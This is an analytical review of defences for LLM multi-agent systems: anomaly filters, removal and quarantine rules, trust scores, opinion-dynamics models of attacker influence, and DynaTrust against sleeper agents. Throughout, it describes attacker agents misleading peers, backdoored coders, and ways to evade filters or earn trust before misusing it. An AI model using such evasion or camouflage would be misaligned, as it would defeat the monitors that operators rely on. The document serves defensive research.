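An extra filter is worth having only if it catches attacks that the others miss. Gosmar and Dahl's text patterns caught no attack that Gemma had missed, but added 27 false alarms. With the more cautious Qwen3 8B, the patterns and a check for suspicious message sequences caught 59 more attacks but added 47 false alarms. Requiring both the patterns and Gemma to flag a message cut false alarms to 23, but caught only 130 of the 500 attacks.

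### Sending doubtful claims to a verifier

For factual errors, He and colleagues use two thresholds. The system delivers a message that scores below the lower threshold, provided no other filter flags it, and drops a message that scores above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the system sends the message and its context to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model linked to web search, to check whether the text is correct. He and colleagues don't report the two values. They write that they chose both with the same objective as the single thresholds, but that objective includes no penalty for running a check and normally has one best value, so it can't determine which range of scores to check.

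An operator can work out both limits from the losses that each action causes. Suppose delivering a malicious message loses 10 points, dropping a harmless one loses 2, and running a check that is always right loses 0.2. If a message is malicious with probability q, delivering it loses 10q on average and dropping it loses 2(1 − q). Checking loses the least when q is between 0.02 and 0.90. Without a verifier, the system should drop any message with q above 0.17. A real verifier makes mistakes, so checking is the best choice over a narrower range.

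A-Trust's scores are not yet these probabilities. He and colleagues trained each classifier on equal numbers of faulty and other messages, while faulty messages may be rare in use. If the scores are accurate for the balanced training mix, a score s corresponds roughly to a real probability q given by

q/(1 − q) = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π),

where π is now the share of messages with that fault. If π is 5%, a score of 0.56, the threshold for factual errors, means a probability of only 6%. The clarity threshold of 0.95 corresponds to 50%. To check messages between probabilities of 0.02 and 0.90, the system would need thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.994 on the original scores.

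### Setting thresholds from ordinary traffic

Few operators have labelled examples of attacks on their own system, but they can record its normal traffic. Shi and colleagues set their thresholds from such recordings alone. They train a model on attack-free runs to reconstruct the simulated state of the agents, and use the size of its error as the score, so high is bad. The threshold is

median + k × 1.4826 × MAD,

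where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median, and k is 3 by default. Errors of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.20 have a median of 0.12 and a MAD of 0.01, which gives a threshold of 0.16. The mean plus three standard deviations would give about 0.24, because the single unusual run raises both. Detection was most stable with k between 2 and 4. Smaller values caused many false alarms, and larger ones let more attacks through.

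False alarms add up here too, because the system raises an alarm if the error for any one agent or for the whole group is too high. If the errors followed a normal distribution, each comparison at k = 3 would give a false alarm 0.13% of the time. Eight agents require nine comparisons, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 1.2% if the comparisons were independent. With 80 agents, it would be about 10%, so a larger group may need a higher k.

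Xu and colleagues instead chose AcMAS's detection threshold by maximising F1 on labelled examples. Unlike Youden's J, F1 depends on the share of attacks in the sample. A detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 8% give an F1 of 0.88 if half the examples are attacks and 0.50 if 5% are. The sample should therefore contain a realistic share of attacks. AcMAS also uses a second threshold, near the upper end of typical malicious deviations, to scale the strength of its correction to the size of the deviation.

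Whichever rule an operator uses, they need a fairly large sample of harmless messages to estimate the false alarm rate. Measuring a rate of 8% to within two percentage points takes about 700 messages. The operator also needs some realistic attacks to estimate how many a threshold will catch.

### The removal rule

The system built by He and colleagues removes an agent if more than 80% of the agent's messages over the last 20 queries were flagged. In their tests, this rule removed every agent they counted as malicious and none of the agents in runs without an attack.

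If an agent sends one message per query, the rule requires at least 17 flags out of 20. In one test, A-Trust caught 77.5% of the messages from an agent with a rewritten role prompt. If it flags each message independently at that rate, the probability of at least 17 flags in a single window of 20 is about 0.31. The probability rises to 0.65 at a detection rate of 85% and 0.87 at 90%.

The perfect removal rate therefore depends on repeated windows. At a flag rate of 77.5%, the chance that at least one window triggers removal is 84% over five separate windows and 98% over ten. A window that moves forward after every query triggers removal sooner. Sending more messages per query makes removal in a single window less likely, because the flagged share stays closer to 77.5%. With five messages per query, the chance falls to 24%.

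The formula from He and colleagues for the share of flagged messages divides by one less than the number of messages. If the formula is applied literally to 20 messages, 16 flags give a share of 16/19, or 84%, which is enough for removal. This raises the chance of removal in a single window from 0.31 to 0.52.

An honest agent with a false alarm rate of 8% has practically no chance of collecting the 17 flags in 20 messages that the rule requires. With a limit of ten flags, the chance would still be only about one in a million, and the system would catch the malicious agent in the example in 99.8% of windows. The higher limit is useful when an honest agent's style repeatedly triggers a filter. If the system flags half of such an agent's messages, the agent has a 59% chance of reaching ten flags in a window but only a 0.1% chance of reaching 17.

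That caution benefits agents that misbehave only some of the time. Assuming a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 8%, the system flags about 46.5% of the messages from an agent that is malicious in half its turns. The chance of removing that agent is then about one in 2,000 per window. He et al. claim that the records expose even short bursts of misbehaviour, but a burst of ten bad messages will almost never trigger this rule, so the message filter alone has to handle them.

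The rule can also remove an honest agent whose messages an attacker rewrites in transit, and He and colleagues count this as a successful detection. Removal stops the attack, but the group loses an honest agent and may have to replace it. Before removing an agent, the system could check whether the message that arrived matches the one the agent sent, for example with a digital signature.

### Restricting an agent before removing it

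An agent's status can also change in steps. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format for reporting an agent's status to the rest of the system. It is a working draft, not an adopted standard. Among its states are normal, under review, sandboxed (working with reduced permissions) and quarantined (isolated). A typical case has three steps:

1. A monitor detects a possible attack, places the agent under review and gives a short reason.
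2. A coordinator compares this alert with others and with the state of the agent's tasks, and may question the agent. It then sandboxes or quarantines the agent, or returns it to normal if it can't confirm the alert.
3. The rest of the system acts on the decision. For a quarantined agent, this means that other components stop sending it tasks and take away its turn to speak.

The agent can't clear a restriction that the monitor or coordinator has set. Publishing the decision also lets the agent's peers know not to wait for a reply.

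This proposal suspends an agent while it is under review, so a single flag is too weak a reason to start a review. With a false alarm rate of 8%, an honest agent has an 81% chance of at least one flag in 20 messages. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype has this weakness because it quarantines a sender after one severe alert, which can be a match with a simple text pattern, and then silently drops the sender's messages.

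Counting flags works better. If the system starts a review after five flags in 20 messages, an honest agent has about a 2% chance of being reviewed in each window. The agent that misbehaves half the time, which the 80% rule would almost never remove, has a 99% chance. The coordinator could sandbox an agent during the review and quarantine it only after ten flags or a confirmed attack. These figures assume that errors are independent, so an operator should check them against the records of agents known to be honest.

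## Limiting how far a distrusted agent can sway the group

Removing an agent takes strong evidence, and a suspect agent keeps arguing with its peers until that evidence arrives. A system can instead let the agent speak but reduce how much its messages influence the others. Weighted voting doesn't do this, because it applies the weights only to the final votes. If an attacker persuades three honest agents during the discussion, discarding the attacker's vote still leaves three wrong votes from agents with good records.

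Abedini and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analysed such limits with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people in a group change one another's opinions. They often call one agent's influence on another an "attention weight", but this is unrelated to the attention weights inside a transformer, which A-Trust reads.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Each agent has an opinion b, such as the probability it gives to a particular answer. After every round of messages, its opinion becomes

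new b = γ × s + (1 − γ) × [α × b + (1 − α) × P],

where P is the weighted average of its peers' opinions. The other quantities are:

- The prior belief, s, is the agent's opinion before it hears from anyone.
- Stubbornness, γ, is the weight that the prior belief keeps in every round.
- Resistance to peers, α, sets how the rest is split between the agent's current opinion and those of its peers.
- The influence weight, w, is the share of one peer's opinion in P. An agent's influence weights for all its peers add up to one.

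Suppose an agent first gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.10 and now gives it 0.30, while its peers' probabilities average 0.60. With γ = 0.11 and α = 0.5, its new opinion is 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.41.

The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the standard version, which has a fixed prior belief and a single parameter for openness to peers. Abedini and colleagues add resistance as a second parameter. Resistance preserves the agent's current belief, even if a peer has just misled it, while stubbornness keeps pulling the agent back to its first answer.

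Once opinions stop changing, both parameters combine into a single number, the peer pull:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

The settled opinion is then (1 − ψ) × s + ψ × P. The agent in the example has a peer pull of 0.80, so its peers' opinions count four times as much as its own first answer.

### Why one stubborn agent can win

An agent with no stubbornness (γ = 0) has a peer pull of 1, whatever its resistance, as long as α is below 1. If four such honest agents are in a complete network with an attacker that never changes its opinion, each keeps averaging in the attacker's opinion, and nothing pulls it back. The discussion can therefore settle only when all four agree with the attacker.

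Lowering the attacker's influence weight delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the attacker's opinion is 1 and the honest agents start at 0, with a resistance of 0.5. At an influence weight of 0.25, the honest agents' distance from the attacker shrinks by an eighth each round, and they reach 0.74 after ten rounds. At 0.05, they reach only 0.22 after ten rounds and pass 0.5 in round 28. That delay is enough if the system stops the discussion after ten rounds.

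Abedini and colleagues suggest raising agents' resistance by telling them to examine a peer's claim before accepting it, and raising their stubbornness through strict role prompts or facts from a verified database. Under their formula, the first measure only delays a distrusted agent's influence unless the other agents also have some stubbornness.

An honest agent that never changes its opinion also limits the attacker's influence. If agreeable agents hear one such agent and an attacker that never changes its opinion either, they settle between the two opinions in proportion to the influence weights. With weights of 0.05 for the attacker and 0.25 for the honest agent, they end 0.05/0.30, or 17%, of the way from the honest agent's opinion to the attacker's. An agent that repeats the result of a reliable calculation could serve as the honest agent.

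### The attacker's share of the final opinion

When all agents have some stubbornness, the group's final average opinion is a weighted average of everyone's prior beliefs. The attacker's share is the weight of its own prior belief in that average. In a complete network of N agents with one immovable attacker, the share is

1/N + (N − 1)/N × ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w)).

The first term is the attacker's own opinion, and the second is its effect on the honest agents. With five agents, a peer pull of 0.8 and equal influence weights of 0.25, the share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60. Reducing the attacker's influence weight to 0.05 lowers the share to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 0.33.

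Abedini and colleagues say that the attacker has taken over when its share exceeds one half. In a complete network, this happens when

w > (N − 2)/N × (1 − ψ)/ψ,

which is 0.15 in the example. This line includes the attacker's own opinion. If the system discards that opinion at the end, only the honest agents matter, and they have moved 37.5% of the way at a weight of 0.15. They reach the halfway point at 0.25, the weight that the attacker gets when everyone counts equally.

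Adding agents or reducing the peer pull also shrinks the share. Ten agents with equal weights would reduce it from 0.60 to 0.38, but each extra agent needs its own model calls. In the group of five, lowering the peer pull from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the share to 0.36, but the honest agents would also learn less from one another. An influence weight can target one agent if the system knows which one to distrust.

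In a star, the attacker's position matters more than its weight. With the attacker at the hub, the share is

1/N + (N − 1)/N × ψ,

or 0.84 in the example. The influence weight doesn't appear in the formula because each outer agent hears only the hub, which therefore has a weight of 1. An attacker in an outer position has to go through the hub. Its share is 0.46 if the hub gives it a weight of 0.25, and 0.27 at a weight of 0.05. It takes over only above 0.31.

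The experiments gave the same order. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of honest agents' answers that started right and ended wrong, on questions that every honest agent gets right without an attacker. In groups of six that debated for ten rounds, the rate averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the attacker in an outer position.

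An attacker can succeed quickly even from an outer position. In one star network, Gemini 3 Flash agents had to choose the software tool that could send a text message, and all five honest agents first chose the right one, "SMS_v2". The attacker claimed that this name was a trap and that the correct tool was "petFood". The hub adopted the claim in the first round, the other four honest agents followed in the second, and none changed back in the remaining eight rounds. Those four received the claim from the hub, which was honest, so a low trust score for the attacker could have protected them only by stopping the hub from adopting the claim.

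### How well the model fits real agents

Abedini and colleagues tested how well the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits the behavior of agents built on six language models. The agents reported a probability for each of five answers in every round. The researchers measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average. The Friedkin–Johnsen model scored 0.85 to 0.98 when fitted to all rounds, and 0.77 to 0.97 when fitted to the rounds up to the seventh and used to predict the last three. The fit was worst for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest of the six language models.

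These scores probably overstate how well the model describes the natural behaviour of language-model agents. The prompts told highly agreeable agents to shift their belief 70 to 80% of the way towards a peer's, and moderately agreeable ones to shift 30 to 40% if the peer exposed a real flaw. Agents that follow such instructions will appear to average opinions. The prediction test is also fairly easy. Opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting no change after the seventh round might also have scored well.

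Some of the results contradict the model. Under the model, more agreeable agents should always be easier to mislead. This held for Gemini 3 Flash in a complete network, where the attack success rate was over 90% for highly agreeable agents and 40% for moderately agreeable ones. But with GPT-5 mini, the rate was 2.5% for highly agreeable agents and 15.5% for moderately agreeable ones. The agreeable agents may have followed the honest majority.

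The model also leaves out the opinions a language model acquires in training. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated discussions of contested topics among Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents. Adding a pull towards an opinion that depends on the language model and the topic cut the error in the estimated average opinion by up to 88%.

Such a pull could make trust weights ineffective. Suppose each honest agent gives a weight of 0.8 to its peers, 0.1 to its own prior belief and 0.1 to an answer its model is biased towards. If the attacker promotes the same answer, the honest agents end up halfway from their prior beliefs to that answer even if the attacker has no influence, because they keep reinforcing one another's bias. Probine and colleagues studied matters of opinion, so the pull may be weaker on questions with a right answer.

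Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) saw a similar drift in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*. They ran 50 Llama 3.2 agents in a complete network, with opinions from −2 to 2. Up to ten agents held a fixed opinion of 2, and the rest started between −1 and 1. Without any fixed agents, the average opinion rose by 0.66 to 0.78 on vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change. On AI regulation, it drifted by only 0.02 without fixed agents, but ten fixed agents moved the others up by an average of 1.49 within ten rounds.

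A Friedkin–Johnsen simulation with ten fixed agents gave a shift of only 0.47, which Berjawi and colleagues present as a difference between language-model agents and the classical model. However, they set the weight of the prior belief at 0.5 instead of fitting it to the agents. A peer pull of about 0.95 would reproduce the 1.49. It would also predict a shift of about 0.53 with two fixed agents, where the real agents moved by 0.25, so a single value doesn't fit both cases. The real agents seem to have given a very small minority less influence than averaging would, and a larger one more. (Berjawi and colleagues write λ for the weight of the prior belief, while *Opinion Dynamics* uses it for openness to peers, so a value copied from one to the other would have the opposite effect.)

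### Putting trust scores in the prompt

Abedini and colleagues propose a defence that gives every agent a trust score from 0 to 1. A central program calculates the scores from questions with known answers. It uses only the answer an agent gives before hearing from its peers, so an honest agent that an attacker later misleads keeps its score. The program writes each sender's score next to its message in the receiver's prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to rank all agents by trust, add up the trust behind each answer, and follow the most trusted agents over a simple majority.

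Abedini and colleagues tested three variants:

- In the warm-up variant, the agents first answer ten questions. The trust score is the square of an agent's accuracy and never changes afterwards. An agent with eight right answers gets 0.64, and one with four gets 0.16, so squaring turns a twofold difference into a fourfold one.
- In the sparse variant, every agent starts at 0.5, and the program updates the scores on a random 20% of the questions.
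- The combined variant starts with the warm-up scores and then updates them in the same way as the sparse variant.

For each update, the program subtracts the agent's trust score from its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) to get an error e. It then changes a running average m and the score:

m ← 0.8m + 0.2e

trust ← trust + 0.4m.

If an agent is always wrong, its trust score falls from 0.50 to 0.46, 0.39 and 0.30 over the first three updates and to 0.12 after five. Five updates take about 25 questions, a quarter of each 100-question test, so an attacker keeps some trust for a good part of the test. The warm-up variant sets the attacker's score to zero before the test begins.

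Trust scores correspond only approximately to the influence weights in the formulas. Suppose the honest agents in the group of five each have a trust score of 0.64, and every agent divides its influence among its peers in proportion to trust. An attacker that answers three of the ten warm-up questions correctly gets a trust score of 0.09 and an influence weight of 0.04, well below the takeover line of 0.15. With six correct answers, it gets a score of 0.36 and a weight of 0.16, just above the line. Ten questions are also a small sample for judging honest agents. An honest agent with a true accuracy of 80% has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which would give it a score of 0.36 or less.

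The table gives attack success rates averaged over the star and complete networks and over two question sets, one on common sense and one on choosing software tools. In the last two columns, the attacker deliberately answers the warm-up questions correctly.

| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
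| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The warm-up variant at least halved the rate for every model when the attacker didn't adapt. The sparse variant lowered the rate for four models but raised it for MiniMax M2.5, which contradicts Abedini and colleagues' claim that trust lowered the rate consistently. The adaptive attacker did far more damage against warm-up scores than an ordinary attacker did against no defence. Adding updates undid much of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence and an ordinary attacker.

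The ordinary attacker is easy to catch because it defends a randomly chosen wrong answer to every question, so it gets nothing right in the warm-up. An attacker that lied on one question in ten would get nine right on average and receive a score of 0.81.

The undefended rates for GPT-5 mini and Qwen match the results the paper reports separately by network. Ministral's undefended rate is 0.49, but its results by network average 0.67 in what appears to be the same setting, so the size of Ministral's improvement is uncertain.

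The scores seem to have helped even with the attacker at the hub, where influence weights can't help according to the formula. GPT-5 mini's rate averaged 0.02 over three positions, so it was below 0.08 at the hub, compared with 0.39 there without a defence. This is probably because trust scores in a prompt, unlike influence weights, don't have to add up to one. Agents are instructed to include themselves in the ranking, so an outer agent that reads a low score for the hub can fall back on its own answer. In the model, the defence then lowers both the peer pull and the influence weight.

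### What the defence costs

The sparse and combined variants need a known correct answer for one question in five. An operator who adds test questions to 1,000 real tasks needs 250 of them to reach that share, and the agents must not be able to tell which questions are tests. The operator can instead check a random fifth of the real work afterwards, but then the scores change only when the checks are complete. A single score also hides differences between types of task.

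A central program must store and distribute the scores. Whoever controls it decides whom every agent believes, so it is a more valuable target than any single agent. Abedini and colleagues say that agents cannot see these scores, but their prompts show the receiver its peers' scores and tell it to state the ranking in its reasoning, which then goes out to other agents. An attacker can therefore learn its own score from its peers' replies and see when it is losing trust. It could also write a false score into its message, so the program should strip such text before adding the real score.

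The method also depends on the model using the score as the prompt instructs. Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, stayed the most vulnerable to an ordinary attacker, with a rate of 0.21 under warm-up scores. As in the negotiations studied by Sarker and colleagues, part of the benefit may come from the instructions alone. A run with shuffled scores would show how much the scores themselves contribute.

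Models also distort numbers when they turn them into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the opinion a program assigned to an agent with the opinion the agent expressed in words. GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama shifted all of them downwards, and Claude exaggerated mainly the negative ones. This is only indirect evidence about trust scores, but it suggests that a score of 0.3 may affect two models differently. The paper's system stores each agent's opinion as a number and updates it outside the language model, with a formula equivalent to a Friedkin–Johnsen step. This lets a program apply an influence weight exactly, but only to opinions it can express as numbers.

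### Cutting links instead of weakening them

A program can also decide which messages an agent receives. If it withholds a peer's message, that peer's direct influence is exactly zero, whatever the receiving model would have done with a low score. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, proposed a method called DySCo that chooses the links again in every round:

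1. Each agent answers alone and states its confidence.
2. For every pair of agents, the program scores the value of a message from one to the other. The score rises with the sender's trust, its confidence, its disagreement with the receiver and its relevance to the task, and falls with the length of the message.
3. Each agent receives short critiques from the two peers with the highest scores. Each critique carries the sender's trust score, and the receiver revises its answer.
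4. The program updates trust from a verifier's grade and from agreement with the majority. It stops when the answers have nearly converged, or after three rounds, and takes a vote weighted by trust and confidence.

With six agents, this cuts the number of messages per round from 30 to 12. Gou and Liu tested it on 300 questions from each of three datasets, with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old OpenAI model.

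| Whom each agent hears | GSM8K (maths) | LogiQA (logic) | StrategyQA (common sense) | Tokens per GSM8K question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 |
| Two random peers | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 4,200 |
| The two most trusted peers | 81.8% | 75.6% | 83.1% | 4,200 |
| Two peers chosen by DySCo | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,500 |

DySCo clearly saves about 70% of tokens, but its gain in accuracy is less certain. It led on all three datasets, but with 300 questions, each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points. Choosing peers by trust alone added only 1.1 to 1.3 points over choosing at random. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing trust from the full method lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 81.5%, and removing the disagreement score lowered it to 82.1%. Gou and Liu don't specify which verifier they used, and one with access to the right answers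 would make the trust scores look better than they would be in practice.

None of these agents was malicious. The scoring rule could favour an attacker, because disagreeing with the receiver raises a message's score. The default weights are 0.30 for trust, 0.20 for confidence and 0.25 for disagreement. On these three factors, a peer with a trust score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 that agrees with the receiver scores 0.42. An attacker with a trust score of 0.1, full confidence and a different answer scores 0.48, so the program would deliver the attacker's message first if the two messages were equal in relevance and length.

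Fewer links then make the problem worse. If each honest agent in the earlier five-agent example hears only two peers, one of them the attacker, and weights them equally, the attacker's influence weight is 0.5 and its share of the final opinion rises from 0.60 to 0.73. DySCo prompts receivers to weigh trusted feedback more heavily, which should reduce this effect but again relies on the model to comply. A safer rule would exclude any peer below a minimum trust score before ranking the rest.

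Gou and Liu warn that agents that happen to be right early, or merely sound confident, may dominate later rounds while minority views disappear. They suggest adding occasional random links. If the group may contain an attacker, the minimum score should apply to those links too.

*BlindGuard* (2025) cuts links more drastically, removing every link to and from an agent once it has flagged that agent as abnormal. This has the same drawbacks as removing the agent, so in a star network the operator needs other links ready to replace a compromised hub.

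## Agents that earn trust and then misuse it

A trust record describes how an agent behaved under past conditions, so it can mislead when those conditions change. An agent with a hidden trigger has the same record as an honest one until the trigger appears. An agent may also do many small jobs well and then misuse the one job that gives it access to something valuable.

Other agents behave well only while a good reputation is worth something to them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied this with a game where one agent can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. No pair meets twice, so a helpful agent can expect help only from agents that have heard about its conduct. After each meeting, the receiving agent tells the whole group how the donor behaved. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual help can last if the game has no end and the agents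 value each round at least c/b times as much as the one before. If everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish agent has no reason to help in it, because nobody can punish it afterwards. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, so a selfish agent never has a reason to help.

Models trained to reason at length mostly behaved as this theory predicts. In open-ended games, four such models helped in 69 to 100% of rounds when agents could report on one another, and never when they couldn't. In games with a known end, the models mostly refused to help, even when agents could report on one another. An agent with a perfect record may therefore stop cooperating when it has little left to gain from its reputation, for example near the end of a project.

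### Heavier penalties and forgetting

After 100 good results from a flat prior, an agent's Beta trust score is 101/102 = 0.99. If the agent then starts misusing that trust, its score drops below 0.5 only after 101 failures in a row. If each failure counts tenfold, 11 failures are enough.

This harsher rule also punishes honest mistakes. An agent that errs 5% of the time settles near

0.95 / (0.95 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.66

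instead of 0.95. An agent that errs 10% of the time settles at 0.47, so a system that removes agents below 0.5 would eventually remove it. New agents are at particular risk. From a flat prior, one failure among an agent's first four results puts its score below 0.3, and an agent with a 5% error rate has a 19% chance of such a failure. A system that uses heavy penalties should therefore wait for a minimum number of results before it removes anyone.

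If a system uses the score only to remove agents, a heavier penalty has much the same effect as a stricter threshold. With a tenfold penalty and a threshold of 0.3, an agent falls below the threshold in the long run if it fails more than 19% of the time. A system that counts each failure once and sets its threshold at 0.81 would remove the same agents. The penalty matters more when the score also determines the weight of an agent's vote.

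Forgetting limits how much credit an agent can save up, which neither version does. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the count of good results never exceeds ten. The table shows how many failures in a row bring an agent's score below 0.5.

| Rule | After 100 good results | After 1,000 good results | Average score of an honest agent with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result counts once | 101 | 1,001 | 0.95 |
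| Failures count tenfold | 11 | 101 | 0.66 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 7 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | About 0.7 |

Forgetting erases bad conduct as quickly as good. After seven failures, an agent needs 13 good results to bring its trust score back above 0.8, and it can then misuse that trust again. Combining the two remedies at these strengths is too harsh, because each error puts an honest agent's score below 0.5. An operator who wants both needs a milder penalty or a longer memory.

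Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, builds both into a method for choosing which agents should handle a query. After each task, the system updates an agent's trust score (high is good) by

trust ← λ × trust + (1 − λ) × (S − R),

where S measures how well the agent kept to the rules and R adds up penalties for such things as false statements, unsafe tool use and leaked data. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent starts at 1. If S − R is 0 every time, the score falls below 0.5 after seven tasks. If the penalties bring S − R down to −1, it takes three.

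Jamshidi also multiplies the score by 1 − exp(−n/ς), where n is the number of tasks the agent has done and ς is a constant. With ς = 20, an agent keeps 39% of its score after ten tasks and 99% after a hundred. This lowers the scores of new agents but doesn't stop an agent that behaves well for many tasks before misusing the trust it has earned.

### DynaTrust

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, proposed a defence designed specifically for sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets them off. It represents the system as a graph, with agents as nodes and permitted communication as links. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 1.0, where high is good. The system then works in four steps:

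1. A small language model, the auditor, reads every instruction that one agent sends another. It passes clearly harmless instructions and refers the rest to a jury.
2. The jury consists of agents whose roles fit the subject and whose trust is high enough. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence. A rating above a strict limit, such as 0.85, counts as a vote to block. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust multiplied by its confidence.
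3. The system updates the sender's trust. A safe verdict adds ω to the good count α, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to the bad count β. Trust is α/(α + β). The factor ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is the extra penalty for unsafe conduct.
4. If an agent's trust falls below 0.3, the system cuts all its links and starts a replica in its place. The replica has the same role and connections but none of the old agent's memory.

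Suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each juror's trust by their confidence gives vote weights of 0.81, 0.40 and 0.54. If only the first juror votes to block, the weighted risk is 0.81/1.75 = 0.46. The strict limit discards some information, since an instruction that every juror rates at 0.80 gets a weighted risk of zero.

The audit also covers trusted senders, which is sensible because an agent's first betrayal can't be predicted from its record. But a sleeper with a good record can still qualify as a juror and cast a heavily weighted vote. New agents also start with full trust, so they can attack without having to earn it first.

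The replica is a good remedy if the fault lies in the agent's memory, such as instructions planted by an attacker, but not if the replica inherits the fault. A replica that runs on the same model would carry any backdoor in it, and one that receives the same altered role prompt would also follow it. An operator should restore the prompt from a clean copy and consider using another model.

### How well DynaTrust worked

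Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents, using four software frameworks and five models. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, were all old by late 2026. The teams received a random mix of tasks, with five ordinary programming tasks for each one that contained a trigger. When a trigger appeared, a compromised coder sent its peers harmful instructions or code modelled on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests.

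The table gives averages over all 20 combinations of framework and model. Attacks that an agent's own model refused do not count as blocked.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks solved | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Isolating agents after one failed check blocked slightly more attacks than DynaTrust, but the teams lost almost a fifth of their ordinary work. AgentShield, an earlier defence that evaluates each interaction without regard to history, blocked 48.7% of attacks on average. DynaTrust's average was 43.7 points higher, although the paper's abstract gives the lead as 41.7%. DynaTrust's lowest result for any combination was 85.4%.

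Part of this success came from using the agents' history. When Li and colleagues switched off the trust updates, the share of attacks blocked fell from about 92% to 80% on average, and false alarms rose from about 2% to 7%. The jury alone blocked 41% of attacks and the auditor alone 7%, so the two together did much better than their separate results would suggest. One possible reason is that the count of blocked attacks includes those prevented by isolation.

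Heavy penalties require an accurate audit, because every false alarm counts as a failure in the sender's record. Li and colleagues do not give the size of the penalty, Ψ. If it were ten, an honest agent with a false alarm rate of 2.2% would have a trust score that settled at 0.82. With the jury alone, the false alarm rate reached 22% in one combination. At that rate and with the same penalty, an honest agent's score would settle at 0.26, and the system would isolate the agent.

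Li and colleagues also followed one team through 100 turns that included 20 attacks. The compromised coder's trust score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered each time. At turn 69 it fell to 0.23, and the system replaced the agent with a replica. The replica's score reached about 0.95 within three turns, and it blocked another attack at turn 89. The 62 turns between the first drop and the replacement contradict the claim that a single malicious act can make trust collapse. Until the replacement, the team depended on the audit to stop each attack.

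This coder began attacking almost at once, so the run is an example of occasional misbehavior. An agent that starts misbehaving after a long clean record is harder to handle. DynaTrust's counts only grow, so a longer record protects the agent more. With a tenfold penalty and a flat prior, an agent with 100 good results would fall below 0.3 only on its 24th detected violation in a row, and an agent with 1,000 only on its 234th. Forgetting old results would limit this protection, but DynaTrust doesn't do that.

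The test also doesn't show whether the system would catch quiet sabotage. The auditor and jury look for harmful intent, which is fairly easy to spot in text modelled on AdvBench. A coder that plants a small error in an otherwise sound program might pass both, and trust in it would rise with every such message.

### Attackers who know the defence

He and colleagues argue that A-Trust and its records withstand attackers who know how the system works. They consider evasion, in which the attacker words its messages to get past the filters, and camouflage, in which the attacker behaves well before it attacks. They tested neither and leave new attacks to future work.

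According to He and colleagues, an attacker trying to evade the filter would need the trust scores to improve its messages step by step, and nobody outside the system can see them. But a compromised agent can often tell from its peers' replies whether a message reached them. The default scoring model is also public, and He and colleagues released their dataset and code, so an outsider could build a close copy of the filter and practise on that.

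He and colleagues also weaken the argument themselves by conceding elsewhere in the paper that A-Trust has more difficulty with messages that are subtle, well formed and similar to harmless ones. An attacker trying to evade the filter would write exactly such messages. They recommend adding other defences to deal with them.

A-Trust ignores the sender's trust record when it scores a message, so a good record doesn't make it more lenient towards later messages. A good record only delays removal. With one message per query, the system removes an agent only when at least 17 messages out of 20 are flagged, so an agent that turns malicious after a clean record can send at least 17 malicious messages before it is removed. At a detection rate of 85%, two or three of the first 17 would go undetected.

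A tenfold penalty on the same flags would lower such agents' trust scores sooner. With a false alarm rate of 8%, an honest agent's score would settle at 0.53. The score of an agent that is malicious in half its turns would settle at 0.10, because the filter flags about 46.5% of its messages. A removal threshold of 0.3 would separate the two if the system has enough results for each.

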